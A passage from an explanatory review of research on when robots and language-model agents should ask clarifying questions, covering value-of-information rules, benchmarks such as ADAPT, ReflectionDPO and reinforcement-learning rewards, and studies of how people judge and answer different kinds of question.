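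4. If the best question has a higher value than acting, the program asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

In the earlier breakdown of the mug example, "near the kettle" had a weight of 0.6 and gave the cupboard a score of 0.8, while "on show" had a weight of 0.4 and gave the open shelf 0.85. If the robot acts now, it chooses the cupboard, for a value of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If it asks which of the two the user wants, it can choose the cupboard after one answer and the shelf after the other, for a value of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.82. Subtracting 0.3 for the question leaves 0.52, which is slightly more than 0.48, so the robot asks.

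#### Why information gain can mislead

A robot that chooses questions by information gain, the expected drop in entropy, doesn't consider how the answer would affect its actions. Suppose a mug belongs to one of eight family members, all equally likely, and the family keeps all its mugs in one cupboard. Asking whose mug it is would gain 3 bits but wouldn't change where the mug goes, so the question has no value. Now suppose the robot is about to put a serving dish in the cupboard, but there is a 10% chance that the user wants to give it away, in which case putting it there would mean a loss of 10. Asking about the dish gains only about 0.47 bits but avoids an expected loss of 1.

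The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* asks whenever its entropy over the user's possible goals exceeds the current cost of interrupting. This rule doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be, so if the robot is equally unsure about a plastic bowl and an heirloom, it is equally likely to ask about either.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of their method. If the score for a response depends only on how certain the program has become, and asking carries no penalty, the value of asking minus the value of acting equals the information gain. They used this result to build REIGN, a version of REVOIR that differs only in that it maximizes certainty instead of the quality of its responses.

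#### Acting first and accepting correction

To allow for the user correcting a mistake, REVOIR can also add the expected benefit of a second attempt to the value of acting. It estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the largest weight. For the mug, that chance is 0.4. If a correction has a penalty of 0.3 and is as informative as an answer, the second attempt is worth 0.82 − 0.3 = 0.52. The value of acting becomes 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.52, or about 0.69. That is more than the 0.52 from asking, so the robot should put the mug in the cupboard and wait for any correction.

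This sum leaves out any harm from the first attempt. The method lets an engineer add a penalty for a wrong action, and the penalty for throwing a mug in the bin would be large.

#### Results on ambiguous questions

The main test was answering questions in text, with no robot. Each question had several reasonable readings. For example, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" has different answers for the 1947 film and the 1994 remake. A language model played a user who meant one of the readings, and another model scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

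With Llama 3.1 8B and no corrections, answering immediately scored 0.495, and a program that was given the right answer and rephrased it scored 0.619. REVOIR scored 0.537 with an average of 1.9 questions and 0.553 with 5.6. REIGN peaked at 0.540 with 5.3 questions, and asking more didn't improve its answers. A method that drafted 20 responses at each turn and took a majority vote on whether to ask scored higher than either, at 0.564, but it processed more than three times as much text as any version of REVOIR.

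The researchers ran REVOIR with seven limits on how much the user would read and write without penalty. When users could correct the answers, the total number of questions and corrections fell at six of the seven limits, for example from 5.6 to 3.9 at the most generous. It rose slightly at the strictest, from 1.9 to 2.2. REIGN's total rose at all seven limits, including from 9.1 to 10.2 at the most generous. REIGN keeps asking questions to become more certain, whether or not the extra certainty would improve the answer.

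Ordinary reasoning was not an adequate substitute for this calculation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4-mini as an agent that reasons in writing before each step and decides for itself whether to ask. Above low reasoning effort, it asked very few questions, and its answers did not improve steadily with effort. The researchers suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to refine its answer instead of considering whether it had understood the question.

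Some of the results depend on the task being conversation, because one answer can cover several readings of a question, while a robot can put a mug in only one place. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering immediately with some reasoning, beat every method that asked questions. It gave long answers that covered several readings, such as listing four actors who had played Santa, and the scoring did not penalise the extra length.

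The simulated users are another reason for caution. In a check with nine people, their verdicts on whether an answer was satisfactory matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases, but people would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Real users may therefore correct the robot less often than REVOIR's test assumed, and the robot learns nothing when someone silently accepts the wrong shelf. REVOIR did cope with a simulated user who dismissed a fifth of its questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." It also outperformed a trained question-asking model in a text-based household simulation, but nobody has yet reported a test on a physical robot.

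With this method, the robot plans only one question ahead. If it needs to know both the colour and the size of a cup to choose better, neither question may seem worth asking on its own, so the robot will guess.

### How people decide whether to ask

People also weigh uncertainty against cost, though they don't follow the rule exactly. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments on this. In the first, 125 people played someone answering a question, such as a bartender whose customer asks "What drinks do you have?" The bar had either four drinks or eight, half of them alcoholic. Participants were told either that customers almost certainly preferred one kind or that they were equally likely to prefer either. They could name one kind, list everything, or ask what the customer wanted.

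When there were eight drinks, participants asked more often if they didn't know the customer's taste. When there were four, not knowing made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they listed all the drinks instead.

The researchers explain this with *expected regret*, the amount a person expects to lose by acting now instead of with full information. It equals the value of a perfect answer to the question, before subtracting the penalty for asking. In their fitted model, a short answer that suits the customer is worth 1, and listing everything carries a penalty of 0.32 with eight drinks and 0.11 with four. If the customer's taste is a toss-up, naming one kind has an expected regret of about 0.49, so listing everything is the better direct answer, with a regret equal to its penalty. The model predicts that people will usually ask when regret exceeds about 0.18, which happens with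 eight drinks but not with four. Versions of the model that left out either uncertainty or penalties fitted the answers less well.

A robot that is very unsure may still not need to ask, if some easy action works whatever the answer is. For example, a robot that doesn't know whether to keep a chipped mug can leave it on the counter.

The second experiment, with 120 people, was closer to a household chore. In one scenario, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Participants rated how likely they were to open each one, ask which one, or do something else. In other scenarios, a mistake was much more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Some uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, but more uncertainty did not raise it further. Making the mistake more serious raised it by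 only about 4 points.

Under the basic rule, the stakes should matter far more than that. A person should open a cabinet without asking if choosing the wrong one would do almost no harm, but should not guess which door to break down. The participants may have treated asking as nearly effortless, since they only had to move a slider. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that a real question takes time and can make the person asking look incompetent, but they did not vary these drawbacks. The results also come from imagined scenes of people helping other people, so they don't establish how often an owner would want a robot to ask.

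### Who sets the costs, and in what unit

Every decision in this approach depends on numbers that someone has to choose. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that an overlong answer wastes time while a broken door may be beyond repair, and that the two have "no obvious common currency". Researchers have used several units, but none is based on measurements of how much a mistake or a question burdens a household.

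Derner has the robot's operator fill in a table of penalties. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 5 for carrying out an ambiguous one, 4 for refusing a clear one, and 1 for asking about a clear one. When the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or ambiguous, and p is the probability that it is clear, acting has an expected penalty of 5 × (1 − p) and asking has one of p. The robot should therefore act when p is above 5/6. If the operator doubles the penalty for a needless question, the threshold falls to 5/7. Derner says the penalties express a preference and are not estimates. The table sets no penalty for asking about an instruction that really is ambiguous, although the user still has to stop and answer.

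Pathak and Krishna use retries as their unit, which suits a robot repairing its own failure but is hard to apply to a user's annoyance. REVOIR's question-answering test uses words. The user sets how many words they are willing to read and write per message, and a message within the limit carries no penalty. A short question therefore carries no penalty even if the robot asks it loudly enough to wake someone.

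*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) breaks the cost down further into the delay to the task, the effort of searching for the answer elsewhere, the interruption, and the time the person spends answering. Separating the last two matters if the robot finds the answer while the user is walking to the kitchen. The robot can then withdraw the question and save the user the time of answering, but it has already interrupted them.

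*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to checking a measure of the effort questions require against people's judgement, though it covers customer-service software instead of robots. Each question scores between 1 and 3 units, with more added if it is hard to read or the program could have found the answer without the user. When two conversations had the same number of questions, people agreed with this measure 75% of the time about which took more effort.

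Zhang and colleagues calculate the break-even point between two ways of asking, but don't estimate how much success a user would give up to avoid one unit of effort. If one robot completes 6 more tasks in 100 than another but requires 3 more units of effort from the user per task, the break-even point is 0.02 tasks per unit. A user who would give up more than that to avoid a unit of effort is better off with the robot that asks less.

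In the same tests, a program that weighed the expected information from each question against the burden of asking it did not reduce the overall burden on users. Its burden score was 30.7 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 29.5 for a program that could ask freely, and it completed slightly less of the work. The program measured how much a question would reveal about the user's needs, not how much the answer would improve the final result, so it only partly tests the rule.

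Rough cost estimates may be enough for many household decisions, because only the ratio of a question's cost to a mistake's cost matters. If a mistake costs 1, the robot makes the same decisions about the mug and the plate whenever a question costs between 0.19 and 0.52, so an owner doesn't need to know whether an interruption is 0.3 or 0.4 times as bad as a misplaced mug.

Rare, valuable objects are harder to handle this way. Suppose one plate in 20 is an heirloom that the robot can't tell from the others, and a mistake with it is a loss of 50, compared with 1 for an ordinary plate. The average loss per mistake is then 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 1 = 3.45. The expected loss from putting away any plate rises from 0.19 to about 0.66, so the robot should ask about every one. If the manufacturer instead assumes one heirloom in 200, the expected loss is about 0.24 and the robot should never ask. The owner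 knows which plate is the heirloom and could point it out once.

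## Training a robot to ask

KnowNo and REVOIR both add a calculation to a language model that has not been trained to ask questions. Researchers can also train the model itself, so that it learns from practice tasks when a question would help, but good example questions are hard to find. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of conversations in which one person directed another through a task, where only 1.6% of utterances asked for more information. Two projects from 2025, both involving researchers at Meta, therefore tell a language model what the user wants and have it work out which questions the robot should have asked.

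### Breakfast for 16 simulated users

ADAPT is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for robots that must discover what a user likes. It has eight breakfast tasks, such as "Prepare omelette for breakfast", and 16 simulated users. Each user has about 14 hidden preferences, of which five or six apply to a typical task. One user wants plant-based milk in the bowl before the cereal, another wants coffee served before the food, and a third is vegan and eats at a standing desk.

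The benchmark runs entirely in text. The robot starts with a list of rooms and furniture and has to search for the food and utensils. There are 232 movable objects in the benchmark, and a kitchen contains about 162 on average, including several kinds of milk, bread and tea. At each step the robot either acts ("Pour milk from milk_carton_0 to mug_0") or asks a question in its own words. A language model simulates the user, answering in a short sentence based on a list of the user's preferences. If the robot asks where something is, the simulated user tells it to search.

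A small program for each preference checks whether the robot met it. The score is the number of preferences met divided by the number met or violated. If the robot fails to make part of the meal, all the preferences about that part count as violated. For example, if three preferences concern tea and three concern toast, a robot that meets all the toast preferences but makes no tea scores 50%. Every preference has the same weight, so serving cheese to a vegan lowers the score as much as pouring the milk at the wrong moment.

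### Learning from a teacher who knows the answer

Patel and colleagues' training method, ReflectionDPO, uses two copies of Llama 3.1 70B as a *teacher*, which is given the user's preferences, and a *student*, which isn't.

1. The student attempts a task, acting and asking as it sees fit.
2. At every step, the teacher looks at what the student has done so far and names the action it would take next. If the two agree, the software skips the step.
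3. If they disagree, the student sees both actions and writes a question that might have led it to the teacher's choice.
4. The software measures how much adding this question to the conversation raises the probability that the student gives to the teacher's action.
5. If the increase is large enough, the question becomes the preferred response for that step. If it isn't, the teacher's action becomes the preferred response, provided the student finds that action reasonably likely. Otherwise the software discards the step.
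6. The software then adjusts the student to favour the preferred response over what it originally did. This last stage is *direct preference optimisation*, the DPO in the name, which also keeps the student close to the original model.

Suppose the student gives serving plain cereal a probability of 0.40 and is about to do it, but the teacher would add almonds, which the student gives only 0.05. (These numbers are invented.) The student writes the question "What toppings do you want on your cereal?", and the probability of almonds rises to 0.20. With a threshold of 0.10, the question becomes the preferred response and serving plain cereal becomes the rejected one. If the student had asked which bowl to use, the probability of almonds would have stayed at 0.05. The software would then probably discard the step, because almonds are too unlikely for the student to learn from without the missing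 information.

Step 5 has one exception. If the student already gives the teacher's action a higher probability than its own, the software uses the teacher's action without considering the question.

The researchers trained on 192 attempts with 12 of the users and kept four for testing, rotating the groups. The attempts produced about 5,000 training examples. The preferred response was a question in 37% of them and an action by the teacher in 48%.

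### Results on ADAPT

The table combines the results of Patel and colleagues with those of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, who later tested REVOIR on the same benchmark with the same Llama model and copied the earlier scores instead of rerunning the other methods. "Familiar" users are those whose tasks or preferences were available beforehand to the methods that used such information.

| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions per task |
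|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained model | 34.7% | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Untrained model that reasons before each step (ReAct) | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Trained on its own best attempts (STaR-GATE) | 34.1% | 33.5% | 2.0 |
| Trained on the teacher's actions, without questions | 17.5% | 16.5% | 0.9–1.0 |
| ReflectionDPO data, plain imitation instead of DPO | 35.3% | 34.9% | 2.9 |
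| ReflectionDPO | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| REVOIR, whole profiles, no examples | 35.0% | 33.0% | 2.0–2.3 |
| REVOIR, single preferences, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, whole profiles, with examples | 49.5% | 50.2% | 2.4 |
| REVOIR, single preferences, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Asks before every action | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22.2–22.4 |
| Teacher, told all the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

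Copying the teacher's actions made the student worse than a robot that never asks. The teacher knows the user's preferences and has no reason to ask, so the student learned to act as if it knew them too, and often guessed wrong. Training on the student's own best attempts didn't help either, probably because even those contained only about two questions. With ReflectionDPO, the robot met about nine more preferences in every hundred than the untrained model, and it did nearly as well with new users as with familiar ones. It also asked more questions when more preferences applied, while the untrained methods asked roughly the same number each time.

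REVOIR, which estimates the value of a question before asking it, did better still with about a fifth of ReflectionDPO's questions and no training. The way it represented the user's wishes made a large difference. In the "whole profiles" version, the language model guesses several complete lists of preferences and weighs them against each other. In the "single preferences" version, it keeps a separate probability for each possible wish, such as 0.7 for dairy-free milk and 0.2 for nuts on the cereal. Without examples, the second version scored about 16 points higher, although both asked about two questions. (Versions that recalculated the weights from the whole conversation at each turn scored within 3.5 points of those in the table.)

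REVOIR's advantage may therefore come as much from guessing typical preferences as from asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues don't report results for a version that guesses in the same way but never asks, which would show how much asking adds. The examples in REVOIR's prompt are the complete preference lists of the 12 familiar users, so when it served one of them, it already had that user's list. The 56.0% for new users is therefore a better guide to an unfamiliar household than the 58.8%, though it is uncertain because results varied by several points between the four groups of test users.

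The other robots could also ask and act in any order, whereas REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking. The researchers regard this as a disadvantage, since the robot can't ask about a choice it discovers halfway through, such as which of three kinds of milk in the fridge to use. The penalty on questions was too small to explain why it asked so few. At 0.0005 per question, the robot should have asked whenever it expected an answer to raise its score by more than 0.05 percentage points. It usually stopped after two questions, so it must have expected almost no benefit from a third.

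ReflectionDPO training also has to be redone for each kind of task. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted it to their ambiguous text questions, using a smaller model, and it did worse than REVOIR. They suspect that the training rewarded clarifying questions that made a stored reference answer more probable, even if those questions didn't lead to a better answer.

### Why always asking isn't enough

A robot that asked 22 questions over one breakfast still left about half of the preferences unmet. Most of this shortfall comes from mistakes in carrying out the task. The teacher was given every preference from the start and still missed about a third of them, because a long recipe has many steps that can go wrong. Patel and colleagues describe the teacher fetching the butter and toasting the bread, then failing to butter the toast. The names the robot gives to the things it makes can also lead to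 mistakes. If it calls the contents of a pan "cheese omelette", it may later treat the name as evidence that it added the cheese.

For new users, the teacher also lost about 34 of the 49 points that the always-asking robot lost. Better questions could recover roughly the other 15. The robot had to ask before every action, which didn't help once it had run out of useful questions. Many of its 22 questions had nothing to do with preferences. For example, it asked "Is the stove set to medium heat?", which it could have checked itself.

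### Rewards for searching, asking and fetching

Ramrakhya and colleagues used *reinforcement learning* to train the robot that has to work out which of several cups the user wants. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually learns to choose actions that lead to a higher total reward. The robot practised in 63 simulated homes with 42 kinds of object. The candidate objects could differ in colour, size, location or a combination of these. The robot could ask only three kinds of question, such as "Is it the red cup?", "Is it on the kitchen counter?" and "Is it the large one?", and the simulated user answered yes or no.

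Deciding automatically whether a question was good is the hard part. The researchers gave Llama 3 a complete description of the room and the identity of the object the user wanted, neither of which the robot had. The model listed the intermediate goals for the task and every sequence of questions that would identify the object. The software then awarded points as follows.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
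| The robot completes the task | +10 |
| It reaches an intermediate goal, such as picking up the right cup | +2.5 |
| It asks a useful question | +1 divided by the number of questions needed |
| It asks a question beyond its budget | −0.05 |
| It takes any step | −0.01 |

By default, the budget is the smallest number of questions that would make the instruction clear. If a task needs three questions, the robot earns 0.33 for each useful one until it has asked three. If four cups are on the same table and the user has ruled out the red one, the robot earns points for asking about the blue cup but nothing for asking whether the cup is on the table, because the answer wouldn't rule out any of them.

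The penalty for an extra question is very small, at 0.06 points including the step, compared with the 10 points earned for completing the task. Leaving aside the intermediate goals, another question is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by 0.6 percentage points. In the earlier mug example, where the penalty for a question was 0.3 times the penalty for a mistake, it would have had to raise that chance by 30 percentage points.

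A question has more tokens than a command such as `pick(apple)`, which lowers its total probability. Ramrakhya and colleagues averaged over the tokens to keep the robot from avoiding questions.

#### Results against prompted models

The researchers tested the robot in 20 new homes, first on familiar kinds of ambiguity and then on harder ones that needed more questions than any in training. In the table, "questions" means the number of questions the robot asked divided by the smallest number needed.

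| Method | Success, familiar kinds | Questions | Success, harder kinds | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a candidate at random | 37.3% | 0 | 23.7% | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, no questions allowed | 33.7% | 0 | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, camera images | 25.2% | 1.9 | 19.8% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o, text description of what it has seen, with examples | 61.8% | 3.2 | 49.2% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, full description of the home, no examples | 56.1% | 3.2 | 47.3% | 2.3 |
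| GPT-4o, full description of the home, with examples | 96.2% | 2.3 | 94.7% | 1.9 |
| Small model, imitating 40,000 demonstrations | 48.2% | 1.5 | 34.1% | 0.8 |
| Small model, reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 2.6 | 65.2% | 2.5 |

The trained model has only half a billion parameters and works from camera images, yet it beat GPT-4o in every test except the one where GPT-4o had worked examples and a perfect description of the home. A real robot has no such description when it arrives in a home. But GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might do much better from images. The robots also moved perfectly, so the tests did not include errors such as dropping a cup.

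Even with the full training, a robot that didn't ask questions did no better than one picking a cup at random. Rewarding good questions mattered just as much. When the researchers gave points only for completing the task, the robot never asked anything and never succeeded, presumably because trial and error rarely led it through the whole sequence of searching, asking, fetching and placing. With points for intermediate goals but not for questions, it asked 3.8 times as many questions as necessary and succeeded in only 34.9% of the tasks with familiar kinds of ambiguity.

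The fully trained robot still asked 2.6 times the minimum number of questions on average, but this ratio varied widely between tasks. A second score gives each success 1 point if the robot asked exactly the right number of questions, half a point if it was off by one, a third if it was off by two, and so on. Counting failures as zero, the robot averaged 0.632 on the familiar kinds of task. Given its success rate, it must have asked exactly the right number in at least two-fifths of its successes. A minority of tasks with very many questions probably raised the average ratio. On the harder kinds, the robot scored 0.324, practically the same as GPT-4o with a text description of what it had seen (0.322). The robot succeeded more often than GPT-4o on these tasks, so its questioning was less efficient when it did succeed.

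An engineer can adjust the balance between success and the number of questions by changing the budget. The researchers trained separate versions that could ask one, two or four questions more than the minimum without a penalty. Versions with larger budgets succeeded more often but also asked more questions.

#### A reward that favours silence

*PACT* (2026), a study of robots that help the same person day after day, describes a reward that is stricter about needless questions. At each decision, the robot earns 1 for rightly staying silent and 1 − c for asking when it needed to, where c is the cost of a question. It loses 1 for staying silent when it should have asked, and c for asking needlessly. If p is the probability that the robot can manage without asking, the expected rewards are

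silent: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

ask: (1 − p)(1 − c) − pc = 1 − p − c

The robot should therefore ask when p is below (2 − c)/3. With c at 0.2, the threshold is 0.6. Even with no penalty for asking, the threshold is only two-thirds, because a needless question also loses the point for acting alone. A robot trained with this reward learns to act without asking even when it has about a one-in-three chance of being wrong. That risk may be acceptable for putting a plate in the cupboard but not for throwing away a mug, and the reward is the same for both.

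### From camera images to movement

The robots described so far choose between ready-made skills, and other software moves the arm. Many newer robots use a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. These models usually learn from recordings of tasks with clear instructions. According to *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026), the language in this training data is much narrower and more repetitive than the way people talk. A robot that has only practised "put the red cup on the plate" has had no chance to learn what to do when someone leaves out the colour.

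Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask-to-Clarify*, trained a real robot arm to ask first and then move. Their system joins a small model that handles images and conversation to a program that generates movements. They trained it in two stages:

1. A large language model looked at 410 photographs of the robot's table and wrote 1,150 conversations, which people then checked. Each starts with an ambiguous instruction, continues with one to three questions and answers, and ends with a clear instruction. The conversation model learned from these to signal whether the instruction is ambiguous, and whether to act or refuse.
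2. The researchers steered the arm by hand through 410 demonstrations of 11 tasks. The movement program learned from these, along with a small component that connects it to the conversation model. The conversation model itself stayed fixed.

When Lin and colleagues let the second stage change even part of the conversation model, the robot completely lost its ability to hold a clarifying conversation. Demonstrations of movement contain no questions, so training on them does nothing to preserve this skill. Yuan and colleagues avoid the problem by using a separate model to decide whether to ask, and training the arm does not change that model.

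In use, the arm stays still until the conversation model has a clear instruction and has confirmed that the object is there. Lin and colleagues report that their system outperformed existing ones across the 11 tasks, which included putting one of three fruits on a plate, pouring from one of three coloured cups, and dropping the right cube through a slot with about a centimetre to spare. But all 11 tasks start with an ambiguous instruction, as do the training conversations, so the results don't show that the robot would follow a clear instruction without asking a question. The user's intention also always concerns something visible, such as a colour, so the robot would need different training conversations to learn to ask where a family keeps its mugs.

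### What a simulated user leaves out

Training takes thousands of conversations, far more than most people would sit through, so these projects use simulated users or written dialogues. ADAPT's simulated user answers the twenty-second question as readily as the first. Its instructions are to be concise and consistent and, if it has no firm preference, to pick something and tell the robot it is flexible. A real person making breakfast before work might say "the usual" or "just make it", or not answer at all.

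How much a robot loses when a user stops answering depends partly on its training. ReflectionDPO doesn't penalize questions, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge, so the student had no reason to limit them. Its robot also tends to explore the kitchen first and leave detailed questions, such as which nuts to put on the cereal, until late in the task. If the user lost patience after three answers, the robot would probably miss many of the preferences it normally discovers. REVOIR would lose less because it asks roughly two questions, all at the start, but its earlier test with a dismissive user didn't cover ADAPT.

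The yes-or-no user in the cup task is even more reliable. Its answers come from a complete description of the home, so they are always correct about which cup the robot means and where that cup is. A real user may have forgotten where the cup is, or may not know which of two tables the robot calls the "light table". The robot in the cup task never had to doubt an answer, unlike the one Cheng and colleagues tested. Ramrakhya and colleagues restricted the conversation so that they could check each question automatically. They expect rewards written by a language model to be less accurate in open conversation.

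Simulated users can also make asking look more necessary than it is. The simulated user in ADAPT speaks only when the robot asks a question, so the robot can't learn from an unprompted objection when, for example, it reaches for butter.

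## What to ask and how to word it

After a robot decides to ask, it has to choose a question. Suppose it finds six unfamiliar mugs on a drying rack, three blue and three white, and each could go in any of eight places. The table compares six questions it could ask.

| Question | What one answer can settle | What the user has to do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does this go here?" | One mug if the answer is yes, but only one place if it is no | Say yes or no | "Yes, if there's room" becomes "yes" |
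| "Does this go in the cupboard, on the shelf or on a hook?" | One mug, if the right place is on the list | Remember the options and pick one | The list leaves out the right place or is too long to follow |
| "Where does this go?" | One mug | Think of the place and describe it | The user doesn't know, or the robot misunderstands the description |
| "Does colour matter?" | Whether blue and white mugs can go together | Think about mugs in general | "Yes" doesn't tell the robot where any mug goes |
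| "Can you show me where this one goes?" | One mug, including details such as which way the handle points | Stop and do part of the job | The robot copies a detail that was accidental |
| "How do you decide where mugs go?" | All six mugs, and any later ones | Put a habit into words | The user forgets an exception, such as the mug that holds pencils |

### Fewer turns or less effort

If the eight places are equally likely, a robot can find the right one with three yes-or-no questions that each halve the options, or with one open question. If it points at the places one by one, it needs about 4.4 questions on average. For six mugs with unrelated places, the totals are 18 halving questions, 6 open questions or about 26 questions with pointing. But if the robot learns that each mug's place depends only on its colour, it needs only two open questions, one for the blue mugs and one for the white.

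Pointing to a place and asking "Does this go here?" works better when the robot already has a good guess. If its best guess has an 81% chance of being right, one question is enough about four times out of five.

The number of turns is only a rough guide to the user's effort. *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared yes-or-no and open questions in an online study with 20 people. Participants looked at a picture of a piece of furniture that a robot had to find, then answered the robot's questions by pressing a button (yes, no or don't know) or by typing. The median answer took 2.69 seconds with buttons and 9.25 seconds with typing, and all 20 preferred the buttons. At those speeds, three yes-or-no answers take about 8 seconds, slightly less than one open answer. A robot that asks the three questions aloud could easily lose that advantage.

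People may have preferred the yes-or-no questions partly because that session was shorter. The questions came from the records of two different systems, so each person answered 13 yes-or-no questions and 27 open ones. Typing probably also made the open questions more tiresome. About 89% of the typed answers had three words or fewer, so people could have said them quickly.

Yes-or-no questions shorten a conversation only if the robot chooses them well. Kwon and colleagues' robot first looks for several candidates, compares them, and asks about something that only some of them have, such as a red box nearby. In simulation, it asked an average of 2.2 questions and reached the right object in 23.7% of searches. Most failures occurred because the robot never found the right object. A version that based its questions on one candidate at a time asked 4.3 yes-or-no questions and succeeded in 17.2%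 of searches. That version did about the same with open questions, asking 4.1 and succeeding in 17.5%.

The comparison works only if the robot has seen the candidates before it starts asking. Seeing them first also lets it ask its questions together. In a second study, Kwon and colleagues had 20 people answer three yes-or-no questions in each of two arrangements, and people could do other work while they waited. In one arrangement, they waited nearly three minutes and then got all three questions about five seconds apart. In the other, they waited about a minute before each question. Fourteen people preferred getting the questions together, and the median response time was a second shorter that way. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 12% of the time. The participants in both studies were also unpaid volunteers in their twenties and thirties,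 recruited through colleagues and acquaintances, so the result only mildly supports looking at all six mugs before asking about any.

### Asking about a feature

People who are learning a task mostly ask about its features. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, showed 12 people two videos of each of four simple tasks, such as stacking coloured circles to make a "sandwich". The participants could question an experimenter before and while they tried each task, and they asked about 41 questions each. The researchers sorted the questions into three types:

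- A *label question* asks whether an action is right ("Is this correct?"). These made up 14%.
- A *demonstration question* asks the teacher to show or suggest an action. These made up 4%.
- A *feature question* asks about one aspect of the task in general. These made up 82%.

The feature questions came in four forms. For the mugs, they would be "Does colour matter?", "Do the mugs on the hooks have to be blue?", "Can white mugs go on the hooks?" and "Which colours can go on the hooks?" Only the last is open, and it was the least common, at 10% of feature questions. The other three are easier to answer but give the robot less information. For example, if the user says that the mugs on the hooks don't have to be blue, the robot still doesn't know which other colours may go there.

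Cakmak and Thomaz then had 18 people teach a humanoid robot, Simon, to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink. Each person guided the robot's arm through each action twice, and the robot asked two prepared questions about that action. At the end, the participants ranked the three types of question.

| Type and example | Time to ask | Time to answer | Ranked smartest | Ranked easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
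| Label: "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 3 people | 10 people |
| Demonstration: "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 2 people | 3 people |
| Feature: "Can I pour at different heights?" | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 13 people | 5 people |

People answered label questions fastest, but the robot had to perform the whole movement first. The full exchange took about 17 seconds for both label and feature questions, and 31 for demonstrations. Some people didn't understand the feature questions until the experimenter repeated them. Excluding those cases, people took an average of 4.1 seconds to answer a feature question.

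The differences in ease could be due to chance, and people disagreed about which questions told the robot the most. Simon always asked label questions about cereal, demonstration questions about salt and feature questions about the soft drink, so people may have been ranking the tasks as well as the questions.

A robot can make a feature question clearer by showing what it means. In the first experiment, people used an action or gesture with 59% of their feature questions, such as trying several grips while asking whether the grip mattered. Simon tilted the bottle to ask about its angle instead of describing the angle in words. A robot with a mug could turn the handle left, then right, and ask whether the direction matters.

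### Asking for a demonstration

A demonstration can convey details that are hard to describe, but the robot may not know which of them matter. If a user puts three mugs at different spots on a shelf, all with their handles pointing right, the direction of the handles probably matters. The different spots could mean that any spot will do, or that the user was concentrating on the handles and forgot about the spacing.

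In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu have the robot name the feature it is unsure about when it asks for another demonstration. They tested this with 12 people who guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug over a table. The mug had to stay upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and from people. The robot asked for demonstrations in three ways: without explanation, after performing the movement it had learned so far, or after naming the feature, such as the distance to the laptop.

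The robot's learned behaviour improved only when the robot named the feature. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, then rose by 0.021. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no explanation and by 0.016 when it showed its movement. Much of the gain came from the software, which gave the new demonstrations more weight on the named feature. Without that weighting, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot named the feature. But the weighting made sense only because the robot had told people what to concentrate on.

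Naming the feature didn't measurably reduce people's workload, since they still had to move the arm. Five people preferred having the feature named, five preferred to see the robot's movement first, and two preferred no explanation. The robot always named the right feature in this study. Naming a wrong one could have drawn people's attention away from the real problem.

### Choosing a feature the user can recall

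The problem is different if the user says "Bring me my mug". The robot then needs to ask about a feature that separates the six mugs and that the user can easily remember. Information gain measures only how well a feature separates them.

*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* adds a ranking of how easily people recall each feature. The researchers had 1,200 people look at a picture of an object, close it, and rank the object's features by how memorable and useful they were for identifying it. For cups, colour came first, followed by illustrations, shape, text, material and size. Text came first for books, drinks and snacks, and size came last for every kind of object.

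The robot asks about the feature with the highest information gain and uses the ranking to break ties. If colour and size each split six mugs into two groups of three, asking about either gains 1 bit, so the robot asks about colour, which ranks higher. If the mugs also come in three materials, two of each, asking about material gains 1.58 bits, so the robot asks about material even though people find it harder to recall.

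The researchers tested the method on 120 scenes from a university campus. Online participants saw a picture, an ambiguous instruction and one question from each of three methods, then answered the questions and ranked them by ease.

| Method | Right object identified | Average rank for ease (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Model words the question freely | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| Model picks one feature itself | 73.7% | 1.97 |
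| Information gain, with the ranking for ties | 88.5% | 1.36 |

The results favour choosing the feature by calculation, but the researchers didn't test information gain without the ranking, so it is unclear how much the ranking helped. They also selected scenes in which one well-chosen feature was enough, left out objects that the vision model had missed, and tested only the first question. Participants had the picture in front of them, whereas someone calling from another room would have to answer from memory.

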